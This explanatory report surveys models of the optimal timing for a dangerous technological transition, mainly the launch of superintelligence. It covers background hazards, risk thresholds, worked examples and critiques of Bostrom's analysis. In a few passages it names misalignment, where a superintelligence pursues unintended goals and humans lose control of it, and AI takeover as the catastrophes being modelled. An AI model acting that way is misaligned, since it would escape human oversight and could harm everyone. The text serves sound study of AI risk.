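# When to undergo a dangerous technological transition: models of optimal timing under ongoing risk

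## What the timing question is

Carrying out some technological transitions could cause a catastrophe, but success would remove dangers that people live with now. The timing question is when to undergo such a transition, if at all. "Crossing" means carrying out the transition, and the crossing date, t, is when that happens. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the usual term is "launch" or "deployment".

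A society has three options. It can make the transition now, while the risk is high. It can prepare for some years and make the transition at a lower risk, accepting the losses from existing dangers in the meantime. Or it can forgo the transition permanently. These options correspond to a transition time t that is zero, positive and finite, or infinite.

The question would be easy if waiting were safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing the development of very advanced AI with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play walks away unharmed. He prefers the comparison with a patient who has advanced heart disease and is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the risk of dying each day is small but adds up. The operation carries a much larger risk on a single day but, if it works, brings years of better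 health. Waiting a while may still be better if a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available. The comparison is weakest on consent, since the patient risks only their own life and agrees to do so.

Modeling the timing question requires a value for each of four quantities, even if one of those values is zero.

- The background hazard is the danger that continues while one waits. The higher it is, the more each year of waiting costs, and the earlier the best date.
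- The crossing risk is the probability that the transition ends in catastrophe. A high crossing risk pushes the date back, but only if preparation is bringing it down. A risk that never falls gives no reason to wait, though it may be a reason never to cross.
- The value of success is what people gain from a crossing that goes well, such as longer lives, better lives or protection from other catastrophes. Waiting postpones the gain and leaves time for something else to destroy it, so a larger gain pulls the date forward. The pull has a limit, because a failed crossing forfeits the same gain.
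- The value of the years before the crossing pushes the date back. The better life already is, the more a failed crossing destroys and the less hurry there is.

### Hazard and survival

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a catastrophe whose hazard stays at 0.01 a month for a year. The twelve monthly hazards add up to 0.12, but the probability of a catastrophe within the year is a little lower, 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

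If an event has a constant yearly hazard h, the chance of avoiding it for t years is e^(−ht), and the average time until it happens is 1/h. Here h is the yearly hazard of human extinction from causes other than the crossing. The yearly chance that an individual dies from any cause is m0 before the crossing and m1 after a successful one. Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 0.025, which gives an average of 40 more years of life and a 78 percent chance of being alive in ten years. A constant m0 is a simplification, because real death rates climb steeply with age.

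When the hazard changes over time, the calculation is similar. One adds up the hazard over the whole period and puts the total in the exponent. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if this total stays finite over an unlimited future. This matters for the option of never crossing. If the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, even a very low one, the chance of survival falls toward zero, although this may take many thousands of years.

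The crossing risk differs from all of these hazards. The distinction appears to have entered the literature with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk*. A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there. Without any effort to deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, sometimes called a transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition and does not in general depend on how long the move takes. A step risk alone therefore gives no reason to go early or late. The reason to go late is usually that preparation can make the step safer.

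One technology can carry both state and step risks. In Gan's model of AI development, state hazard builds up for every month that an AI model of a given capability exists, and step hazard builds up with every gain in capability. If developers make the same gains more slowly, they add months of state hazard without changing the step hazard. During a pause, only state hazard continues to build up. Gan compares this to mountaineering, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed. Most of the simpler timing models treat all of the new technology's danger as step hazard.

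### The preparation curve and the stopping time

The crossing risk at date t is p(t), and its value today is p0. People face this probability once, on the day they cross, so it is not a rate per year. The preparation curve shows how p(t) falls as preparation continues. In the simplest case, the risk falls by the same fraction g every year, so p(t) = p0 e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g) is the preparation rate. A fall of 10 percent a year gives an r of about 0.105.

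To keep the arithmetic comparable across models, this report uses a running example in which the crossing risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year (p0 = 0.5, r = 0.105). The table pairs it with two background hazards, Bostrom's 0.025 for an individual and a purely illustrative 0.001 for humanity as a whole.

| Years of waiting | Crossing risk | Chance that humanity has survived the wait (h = 0.001) | Chance that a given person has survived the wait (m0 = 0.025) |
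|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 29.5% | 99.5% | 88.2% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 99.0% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 6.1% | 98.0% | 60.7% |

The 50 percent is an assumption made for illustration. Nobody has measured the crossing risk for any transition of this kind, and researchers who need a number mostly say so. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calls the extinction hazards in his first model "completely made up". The example still shows how the benefit of preparation shrinks over time. The first year takes five percentage points off the crossing risk, the tenth about two, and the twentieth less than one. The background hazard stays constant, so a person who is still alive after nineteen years faces the same 2.5 percent chance of dying in the next year as at the start. Eventually another year of preparation does more harm than good.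 The crossing risk at which that happens is the risk threshold, p*.

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Someone watches a process unfold and may end it at a time they choose, called the stopping time, for a payoff that depends on that time. Here, "stopping" means ending the wait by undergoing the transition, not halting the technology. Someone who waits can still undergo the transition later, but it can't be reversed.

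If the hazards and the preparation curve are known in advance, as in the running example, the decision-maker can work out the best crossing date at the outset. If news about the risk arrives during the wait, the solution is a rule for what evidence is good enough to cross on, rather than a fixed date.

### Whose losses count

The table has two survival columns because there are two ways to count the losses from waiting. A person-affecting view, as used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the value of lives whose existence depends on what people do now.

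On a person-affecting view, the hazard that matters is m0. Bostrom estimates that about 170,000 people die every day, and those who die before a successful transition never benefit from it. On an impersonal view, these deaths are still bad, but humanity outlives them and other people can benefit later. Extinction would permanently rule that out, so the hazard that matters most is h. Under the table's assumptions, m0 is 25 times as large as h. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore disagree widely about when the transition should happen.

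Bostrom drew this contrast much earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper argued that, on a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of those it kills, and the absence of later generations is no further loss. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. Bostrom's wording also included people who will exist in the future, but in practice this adds few people to those now alive. Any decision large enough to change the course of history also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so it makes hardly any future individuals better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

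### Superintelligence and other cases

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across practically all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Gan, following the forecasting group AI Futures Project, models progress toward AI that "dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", while Bostrom does not define the term precisely because his argument does not depend on a precise definition. The feared catastrophe is misalignment, in which such a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people lose control of it, perhaps fatally.

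Papers on the timing question treat AI as the leading case because its possible benefits and dangers are both so large. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could speed up medicine enough to cure diseases and reverse aging, and could help to prevent wars and counter engineered pathogens. It might therefore lower both m0 and h, which few other technologies could do. Jones adds that the benefits and dangers are correlated. The AI most likely to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human existence, so if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the benefits will probably be smaller too.

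A single crossing date fits AI imperfectly, because many companies release many systems over years, and there may never be a day on which anyone "launches superintelligence". Bostrom concedes this but defends the single date as a simplification that brings out a structure which should also hold for messier processes. That seems reasonable if most of the danger lies in one step, but less clearly so if the danger is spread over many small ones.

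Technologies other than AI can raise the same timing question. Some biological capabilities might permanently reduce the danger from pandemics but increase it for a few years during development. Geoengineering, a deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, might remove the worst risks of warming, but it could also cause a catastrophe if deployed badly. In both cases, delay allows more preparation but prolongs exposure to the existing danger.

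### Where the models come from

The mathematical tools are older than the worry about AI. Gan traces part of them to environmental economics, where authors since the 1970s have modeled catastrophes whose probability depends on something a planner controls, such as a stock of pollution. The question of when to undergo the transition came from moral philosophy. In 2003 Bostrom weighed the loss from delaying technological development against the risk of never reaching its benefits. His 2014 book drew the distinction between state and step risks and applied it to AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom judged the dangers of the world before AI to be low compared with those of the transition itself.

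Binder (2021) then reduced the choice to a minimal model, which Bostrom describes as trading accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of the transition. Economists approached the question through growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, which circulated in 2023 before appearing in a journal, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption and carries a constant hazard of extinction. Jones's planner chooses a length of use rather than a date. In the simplest version, all the growth and danger arrive at once, preparation plays no part, and a society that leaves the AI switched off is perfectly safe.

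Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute that last assumption. In their 2024 text, the hazard depends on the level of technology already reached, and the choice is how fast to move through the levels. In the 2025 version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, they object that a growing literature treats stagnation as safe even though risky technologies already exist, and they look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk.

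The two models from 2026 return to the question of delay, but with different decision-makers. Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy, then adds time preference, quality of life, risk aversion and safety tests. Gan's decision-maker is a regulator who does not know how productive safety research is. The regulator wants to promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on how late each stage of AI development may arrive, but has to write the rules before learning whether the research is productive enough to keep both promises.

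## Choosing the date that maximizes survival

In Binder's 2021 model, the only aim is for humanity to come through the transition safely, no matter when it happens. The model needs only two inputs, the background hazard and the preparation curve. Bostrom focuses on the interests of people now alive and leaves this version of the question for later work, so Binder's model is still the natural place to start.

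Two things have to go right. Humanity has to survive until the crossing date t, which has probability e^(−ht), and the crossing then has to succeed, which has probability 1 − p(t). The overall chance of success is the product of the two:

V(t) = e^(−ht) (1 − p(t))

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. A failed crossing means extinction, while a successful one leaves humanity permanently safe and free to achieve its potential. Binder also assumes that every attempt to cross results in a crossing. If an attempt can instead end without a crossing and do little harm, that possibility reduces the gains and losses from trying by the same factor, so it doesn't change whether trying is a good idea.

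### When to stop waiting

The derivative of V with respect to t is

V′(t) = e^(−ht) [−p′(t) − h(1 − p(t))]

where −p′(t) is the speed at which the crossing risk is falling. V keeps rising as long as the bracket is positive, which is the same condition as

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > h

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the chance that a crossing succeeds. The rule is to wait while this rate exceeds the background hazard, and to cross when the two are equal. Bostrom describes the optimum as the point where the "proportional rate of safety improvement" equals the background hazard. He is referring to the growth rate of 1 − p(t), which is easy to confuse with the preparation rate r. In the running example, r stays at 0.105 and never falls to h.

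In that example, the first year of preparation raises the chance of a successful crossing from 50 to 55 percent, a proportional gain of 10 percent. If the annual extinction hazard h is 0.1 percent, waiting that year clearly improves the chance of survival. By year 20 the proportional gain has shrunk to about 0.7 percent a year, which is still almost seven times the hazard.

If the crossing risk is falling by more percentage points a year than h, waiting a little longer improves the chance of survival, however high or low the risk is. This is because 1 − p(t) is never more than 1, so dividing by it never makes the left side smaller.

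Gan generalizes the condition to a pause partway through AI development. The value of a month's pause is mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard during the pause. The hazard of waiting comes from outside the technology in Binder's model, but in Gan's it is the AI's own state hazard, which grows with capability. Gan considers an 18-month development period with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. With the usual share of computing power going to safety research, a month's pause at the outset removes 0.117 of that hazard. From shortly before month 16, a pause no longer improves the chance of survival, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

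### The threshold and the 38-year wait

With an exponential preparation curve, p(t) = p0 e^(−rt), the crossing risk falls at the speed rp(t). The condition for crossing becomes rp/(1 − p) = h, and solving for p gives the risk threshold:

p* = h / (h + r)

The starting risk p0 does not appear. It affects how long the wait lasts, but not the level of risk at which the wait should end. The best crossing date is

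t* = (1/r) ln(p0/p*)

or today, if the risk is already below the threshold. Doubling p0 adds ln 2/r to the wait, which is 6.6 years when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

Binder's own case assumes a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a crossing risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The threshold is then 0.001/0.106, or about 0.94 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that actors who care mainly about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

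In the running example, preparation takes about 38 years to lower the risk of the crossing from 50 percent to that threshold. Humanity has a 96.3 percent chance of surviving the wait, and the crossing then has a 99.1 percent chance of succeeding, so the overall chance of success is about 95 percent. Most of the 4.6 percent chance of failure comes from the wait, with background catastrophe accounting for 3.7 percentage points and the crossing for 0.9.

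At h = 1 percent the threshold rises to 8.7 percent, the wait shrinks to about 17 years, and the overall chance of success drops to 77 percent.

| Crossing date (years from now) | Crossing risk | Overall chance of success, h = 0.1% | Overall chance of success, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 17.4% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| 17 | 8.3% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| 30 | 2.1% | 95.0% | 72.5% |
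| 38 | 0.9% | 95.4% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 94.9% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 38-year wait is only a rough recommendation, even within the model. At the lower hazard, crossing eight years early or twelve years late lowers the chance of survival by only about half a percentage point, whereas crossing today lowers it by 45 points.

The best date also responds only weakly to the hazard. Making h ten times as large brings the crossing forward by 21 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes alone give humanity a yearly extinction hazard below one in 870,000. If that were the only danger, and preparation could keep cutting the crossing risk by 10 percent a year, the best wait would still be only about a century. This result depends heavily on the second condition, which requires the crossing risk to fall to about one in 90,000.

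### Why waiting for ever fails

At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years, about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000, and no chance of lasting forever. Any crossing that might work therefore improves the chance of surviving indefinitely. Even if the crossing risk were stuck at 99 percent, crossing would raise that chance from zero to 1 percent. The best choice in the model would then be to cross at once, because preparation would not reduce the risk.

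The same argument works when the hazard varies, as long as it never drops below some positive level h. The chance of success after waiting t years is then at most e^(−ht), even if the crossing has become perfectly safe by that time. Crossing today succeeds with probability 1 − p0, so waiting longer than ln(1/(1 − p0))/h years cannot be optimal, whatever shape the preparation curve has. With a crossing risk of 50 percent today, that limit is 693 years at a hazard of 0.1 percent per year and 69 years at 1 percent.

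Going back to a safer period would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers. If the world were sent back enough times, a catastrophe would presumably happen.

If the background hazard falls toward zero by itself, humanity may survive for ever without crossing. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks when anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilization, has a chance of lasting for ever. Eubanks measures the total danger in "years at risk", the number of years at the initial hazard that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. If the hazard falls by 1 percent a year, there are 100 years at risk, and if it falls by 10 percent a year, there are 10. With an initial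 hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a humanity that never crossed would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving for ever in the slower case and about a 99 percent chance in the faster one.

Never crossing is then a serious option, at least for someone who thinks a long future without the transition would be as good as one with it. Whether to cross at all depends on how the crossing risk compares with all the background danger still to come. In the running example, if the hazard starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best date is about 42 years away instead of 38. By then the crossing risk is 0.6 percent and the remaining background danger is about 6 percent, so crossing is still clearly better than never crossing. But if the hazard falls by 10 percent a year, as fast as the crossing risk does, the crossing risk is always about fifty times as large as the danger it would remove,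 so never crossing is better than crossing on any date.

A hazard can also fall toward zero too slowly to allow permanent survival. If the hazard in year n is proportional to 1/n, the total grows without limit and the probability of surviving for ever is zero. If it is proportional to 1/n², the total is equivalent to about 1.64 years at the first year's hazard. In Eubanks's data storage example, someone who adds one backup drive every year and replaces the drives that fail has a 29 percent chance of keeping the data for ever, even if each drive has a 50 percent chance of failing in any given year. This result requires the drives to fail independently, because any constant yearly chance of losing them all at once, however small, reduces the long-run probability to zero.

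Researchers dispute whether the hazard facing humanity will fall fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for hope. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may therefore rise for a time and then fall. They acknowledge Thorstad's (2022) complaint that writers have mostly asserted such a "time of perils" without defending it strongly. Their mechanism relies on continued growth, so a society that delays one technology by halting progress in general can expect little benefit from it.

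### Where the assumptions matter

The rule compares only the next moment's gain and loss, so it can select a date that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Finding the best date requires comparing whole paths. Binder acknowledges in a footnote that growth in the chance of success may pick up again after a slow period. Suppose preparation in the running example goes normally for ten years, stalls for fifteen, and then resumes at the old rate. During the stall the gain is zero, which is less than any positive hazard, so the rule selects year 10. At h = 0.1 percent, crossing then gives an 82 percent chance of success, while waiting out the stall and crossing in about year 53 gives 94 percent. At h = 1 percent, crossing in year 10 is better, with a 75 percent chance of success compared with 67 percent for waiting.

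Researchers have made this mistake. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model so that a society can pause AI, and each year of pause cuts the yearly risk of running AI by 10 or 20 percent. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had led to local rather than global optima, and that the corrected code found worthwhile pauses missing from the original results.

A more basic worry is the assumption that success ends all danger. Gan also assumes this in the baseline, on the grounds that a highly capable AI still under human control could help to align its successors. That may be too optimistic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which considers what happens if AI research squeezes a century of technological progress into a decade, describes a range of challenges well beyond AI takeover and engineered pandemics. It also discusses when people can't leave a problem for an aligned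 superintelligence to solve.

Whether danger after the crossing changes the best date depends on the kind of danger. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that even a successful crossing later ends in disaster, for reasons that no preparation affects. The overall chance of success in the running example drops from 95 to 86 percent, but the best date stays the same. A continuing hazard changes the date. It makes surviving forever impossible, so the aim has to be survival to some distant date, and waiting adds only the difference between the hazards before and after the crossing to the total risk. That difference replaces h in the threshold. If success halves the background hazard, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the threshold halves to about 0.5 percent and the wait grows to 44 years. If success doesn't lower the hazard, there is no reason to cross in this model.

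Binder also leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, such as a future of vast suffering, but notes that they would be easy to add. If success has a value of 1, extinction 0 and a failed crossing −c, the threshold becomes h/(h + r) divided by 1 + c. If a failed crossing is on average nine times as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk is a tenth of what it was and the wait in the running example lasts about 60 years. The case against waiting for ever also depends on assuming that failure is no worse than extinction. Under that assumption, accepting a 99 percent risk makes sense if the alternative is certain extinction. If failure can be worse, some gambles are worse than extinction, and never crossing is the better choice if preparation never makes the risk low enough. Terrible outcomes from background causes would favor crossing sooner, since they make waiting worse.

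Finally, the model gives no value to anything that happens before the crossing. Binder justifies this on the grounds that success would be worth far more. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a humanity that never crosses lasts 1,000 years on average. If success is worth a million years of civilization as it is now, ignoring the years before the crossing makes almost no difference. If it is worth 2,000 years, counting them halves the threshold. If it is worth less than 1,000 years, humanity does better never to cross, even when the crossing is perfectly safe.

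## Choosing the date that maximizes the life expectancy of people now alive

Unlike Binder's model, Bostrom's is person-affecting, so every death during the wait counts as a loss. Bostrom regards the interests of existing people as one part of a fuller view and thinks they are worth working out separately. He doesn't argue that the person-affecting view is the right way to value the future.

### Now or never

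The simplest version allows two choices, making the transition today or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 more years to live. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result.

Bostrom assumes that after a successful transition, medicine can hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent a year. At a constant 0.07 percent, the average remaining life is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. He calls this assumption conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill young adults. When readers questioned the figure, he said he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration.

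If crossing today kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97.1 percent. If a year of life has quality q0 before the crossing and q1 after it, the condition becomes

x < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0)

The break-even risk rises to 98.6 percent if life after the crossing is twice as good as life now, and to 99.7 percent if it is ten times as good. This risk is the chance that everyone dies, which may be lower than the chance of misalignment because some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. Bostrom therefore thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher still, plausibly even 100 percent.

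### When waiting is possible

The break-even risk is so high because the only alternative is to go without the benefits for good. Once people can wait and prepare, the question becomes how much risk to accept on the day they cross. A person's life expectancy, if the crossing happens at date t, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) (1 − p(t))/m1

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the crossing. The second is the chance of being alive at the crossing, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m1 years that follow. With p(t) = p0 e^(−rt), the derivative is

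E′(t) = (e^(−m0 t)/m1) [r p(t) − m0 (1 − p(t)) + m1]

Inside the brackets, the first part is the gain from a safer crossing. The second is the loss from people dying who would otherwise have lived to benefit. The third is the value of the time lived while waiting. Setting the sum to zero gives the risk threshold:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Apart from the small m1, this is Binder's threshold with the individual's hazard m0 in place of humanity's hazard h, and the best date is again t* = (1/r) ln(p0/p*). If r is zero, meaning that preparation does not reduce the risk, p* is 97.1 percent, which is the now-or-never figure.

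In the running example, the crossing risk falls to the threshold of 18.6 percent after 9.4 years. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points, which adds 70 years to life expectancy. The risk of dying during that year subtracts about 19 years, and the year itself adds one, for a net gain of about 52. In the tenth year, for someone still alive at its start, preparation adds about 27 years and the risk of dying subtracts about 28, so waiting brings no further gain.

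| Crossing date (years from now) | Crossing risk | People now alive who die before the crossing | Life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 5 | 29.5% | 12% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 18.6% | 21% | 910 |
| 20 | 6.1% | 39% | 813 |
| 38 | 0.9% | 61% | 561 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

In Binder's model, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of success is highest, at 95 percent, if it crosses in year 38. But waiting that long gives people now alive a lower life expectancy than crossing today. Their life expectancy is highest if humanity crosses after 9.4 years, which lowers its chance of success to about 81 percent.

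Recalculating the best date each year would not postpone the transition forever, a possibility raised by a reader of Bostrom's paper. The people alive next year will again have about 40 years left on average, but the calculation recommends going ahead once the risk falls to a certain level, and preparation brings the risk closer to that level. After five years of preparation, the risk in the example is 29.5 percent and the remaining wait is 4.4 years.

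A more serious problem is the constant death rate. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a population of about 8 billion, is roughly 0.8 percent a year, less than a third of the 2.5 percent in the model. Both figures can be right, because most people are far from old and their deaths are decades away. But a constant death rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years, so the model overstates the harm of a short wait. With m0 at 0.8 percent, the threshold in the running example falls to about 6 percent and the wait grows to about 19 years. People now alive will die at a rising rate as they age, so the best wait for them as a group is between 9.4 and 19 years.

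### Fast and slow preparation

Bostrom calculates how long it is best to wait for a range of starting risks and rates of progress. The table gives most of his results, together with the threshold for each rate.

| Yearly fall in crossing risk | Risk threshold | Wait from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None | Never cross |
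| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | None | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

The paper mistakenly prints 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk falling by 1 percent a year. A reader who recomputed the results found that the formula gives 31.4 years.

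Fast preparation shortens the wait because the risk soon becomes low enough to accept. When the risk falls by 90 percent a year, people should wait until it reaches about 1 percent, which takes two years even from 99 percent. Slow preparation also favors an early transition. The same share of people die in each year of waiting, however little the risk falls, so a high risk becomes worth taking when progress is slow. When the risk falls by 1 percent a year, a 50 percent risk is already well below the threshold for going ahead.

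When the starting risk is below the 97.1 percent break-even, the optimal wait is longest at intermediate rates of preparation. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a constant rate, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, reached when the risk falls by between 7 and 8 percent a year. If it starts at 80 percent, the maximum is about 20 years. Above the break-even, slower preparation always means a longer wait, which grows without limit as the rate of preparation approaches zero.

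A short wait can therefore be optimal either because safety work is going so well that it will soon finish or because it is going so badly that there is no point in waiting for it. Someone who wants to use the model to argue for speed has to say which of these is the case.

### What the 97 percent means

In a footnote, Bostrom notes that the crossing risk can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter on the forum version pointed out that the break-even calculation therefore treats a 97 percent chance of extinction the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying. The commenter argued that the first is even worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have descendants.

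Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that, under the stated assumptions, crossing raises life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The calculation leaves out how gains and losses are distributed and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth, though his later models add some of what is missing. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers are the same.

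The commenter accepted the first point but said the parallel holds equally well at lower risks. If the crossing risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best date is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent. Life expectancy is then 774 years. A few more decades of preparation would make the risk small.

Bostrom's answer shows that the 97 percent is not a recommendation, but it doesn't resolve the commenter's objection. Both bargains have the same average life-years, so anyone who thinks one is worse is relying on something the average leaves out.

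The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead!*, where he reads the paper as a case for rushing. He notes that in some cases the best choice is to launch at once even at a risk of 95 percent. In the basic model, this holds only if safety work makes no progress. With progress of even 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 17 years. Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions he has chosen to publish. Bostrom writes in the paper that the analysis supports no particular policy on its own, but he also offers a practical slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a vague argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

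### What life-years leave out

In a comment on the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit listed some things people want that a count of life-years misses: that their children have happy lives, that the world doesn't end, and that they live in a world they understand. Häggström similarly thinks the average person would say they'd accept less than even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and Bostrom has none showing that people would accept 18.6 percent.

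Bostrom had considered some of these wishes. Grandparents may want a later transition for the sake of their grandchildren, but younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He responds to the wish to understand the world by pointing out that most people already don't understand most technology, and that AI could explain more of it. He says the wish that the world not end belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he has put off.

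The last reply is the weakest. If someone alive today wants humanity to continue, a person-affecting view that counts existing people's preferences has to count that one. Nothing obvious cancels out this preference, whereas concern for parents may cancel out concern for children.

Even a modest preference of this kind delays the date considerably. Another commenter supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the crossing risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, waiting eight months maximizes life expectancy, at 1,120 years. Accepting 1,008 years instead extends the wait to 11 years. In the running example, the same sacrifice moves the crossing from year 9.4 to between years 19 and 20 and cuts the risk from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. The 10 percent figure is also an assumption, but both examples show that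 life expectancy falls slowly after the best date while the crossing risk keeps falling fast.

### How much life success adds

The results also assume that success soon brings very long life. The forum summary *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* identifies this as a premise of the paper, although the summary's author accepts it. The same summary faults the paper for ignoring outcomes worse than extinction. In the model, a failed crossing ends everyone's life, and the model would count decades of misery under a hostile AI as extra years of life.

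The running example contradicts one reader's claim that the answer depends entirely on the choice of 1,400 years, and that using a million years instead would make immediate launch optimal in all but extreme cases.

| Life expectancy after success (years) | Break-even risk, now or never | Risk threshold | Best wait (years) | Life expectancy with the best wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 6.4% | 19.5 | 50 |
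| 100 | 60% | 11.5% | 13.9 | 74 |
| 200 | 80% | 15.3% | 11.2 | 138 |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 18.6% | 9.4 | 910 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.996% | 19.2% | 9.1 | 644,000 |

If a successful transition gives people more than about 200 years of life, the exact number hardly affects the best date, because a longer life after success increases both the loss from dying before the transition and the loss from a failed transition.

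The answer is very different if success adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because aging itself proves hard to treat. Crossing today at a 50 percent risk would then give people 30 years on average, less than the 40 they would have by never crossing. It is still worth crossing eventually, after 19.5 years of preparation, but the gain over never crossing is about ten years of life instead of 870.

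Unequal access can have the same effect. The average gain would also be 20 years if 1.5 percent of people got the full 1,400 years and everyone else got nothing. A commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might benefit. Success would then add less than five hours to the average life, and almost no crossing risk would be worth taking.

A delay in delivering the treatments lowers life expectancy but barely changes the best date. Suppose death rates stay as they are for ten years after a successful crossing, while trials finish and production grows. Life expectancy at the best date then drops from 910 years to about 716. The delay follows the crossing whenever the crossing happens, so it gives little reason to change the date.

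Long life might also come without superintelligence. A commenter complained that Bostrom models progress in AI safety in great detail but never estimates the chance of such a medical breakthrough. The paper does calculate that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer crossing with a lower risk of death than they would face over ten years at current rates. In the running example, cutting m0 by 90 percent from the start extends the best wait from 9.4 years to about 32. If medicine brought the death rate down to m1, the threshold would be zero, and the crossing would no longer increase anyone's life expectancy.

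Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later transition, but notes that this progress has been slow so far. He adds that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as a reason for any pause to come late in AI development.

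## What the timing of risky surgery shows

The models of Binder and Bostrom use assumed numbers. Doctors face the same kind of choice when a disease and the operation for it can both kill, but they have records of how often each does. One well-studied case is the abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery where it passes through the abdomen. Small aneurysms usually cause no symptoms, but they tend to grow, and most people whose aneurysm ruptures die. A surgeon can prevent rupture by replacing the weak section of artery with a graft, but some patients don't survive the operation.

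### Two trials of early surgery

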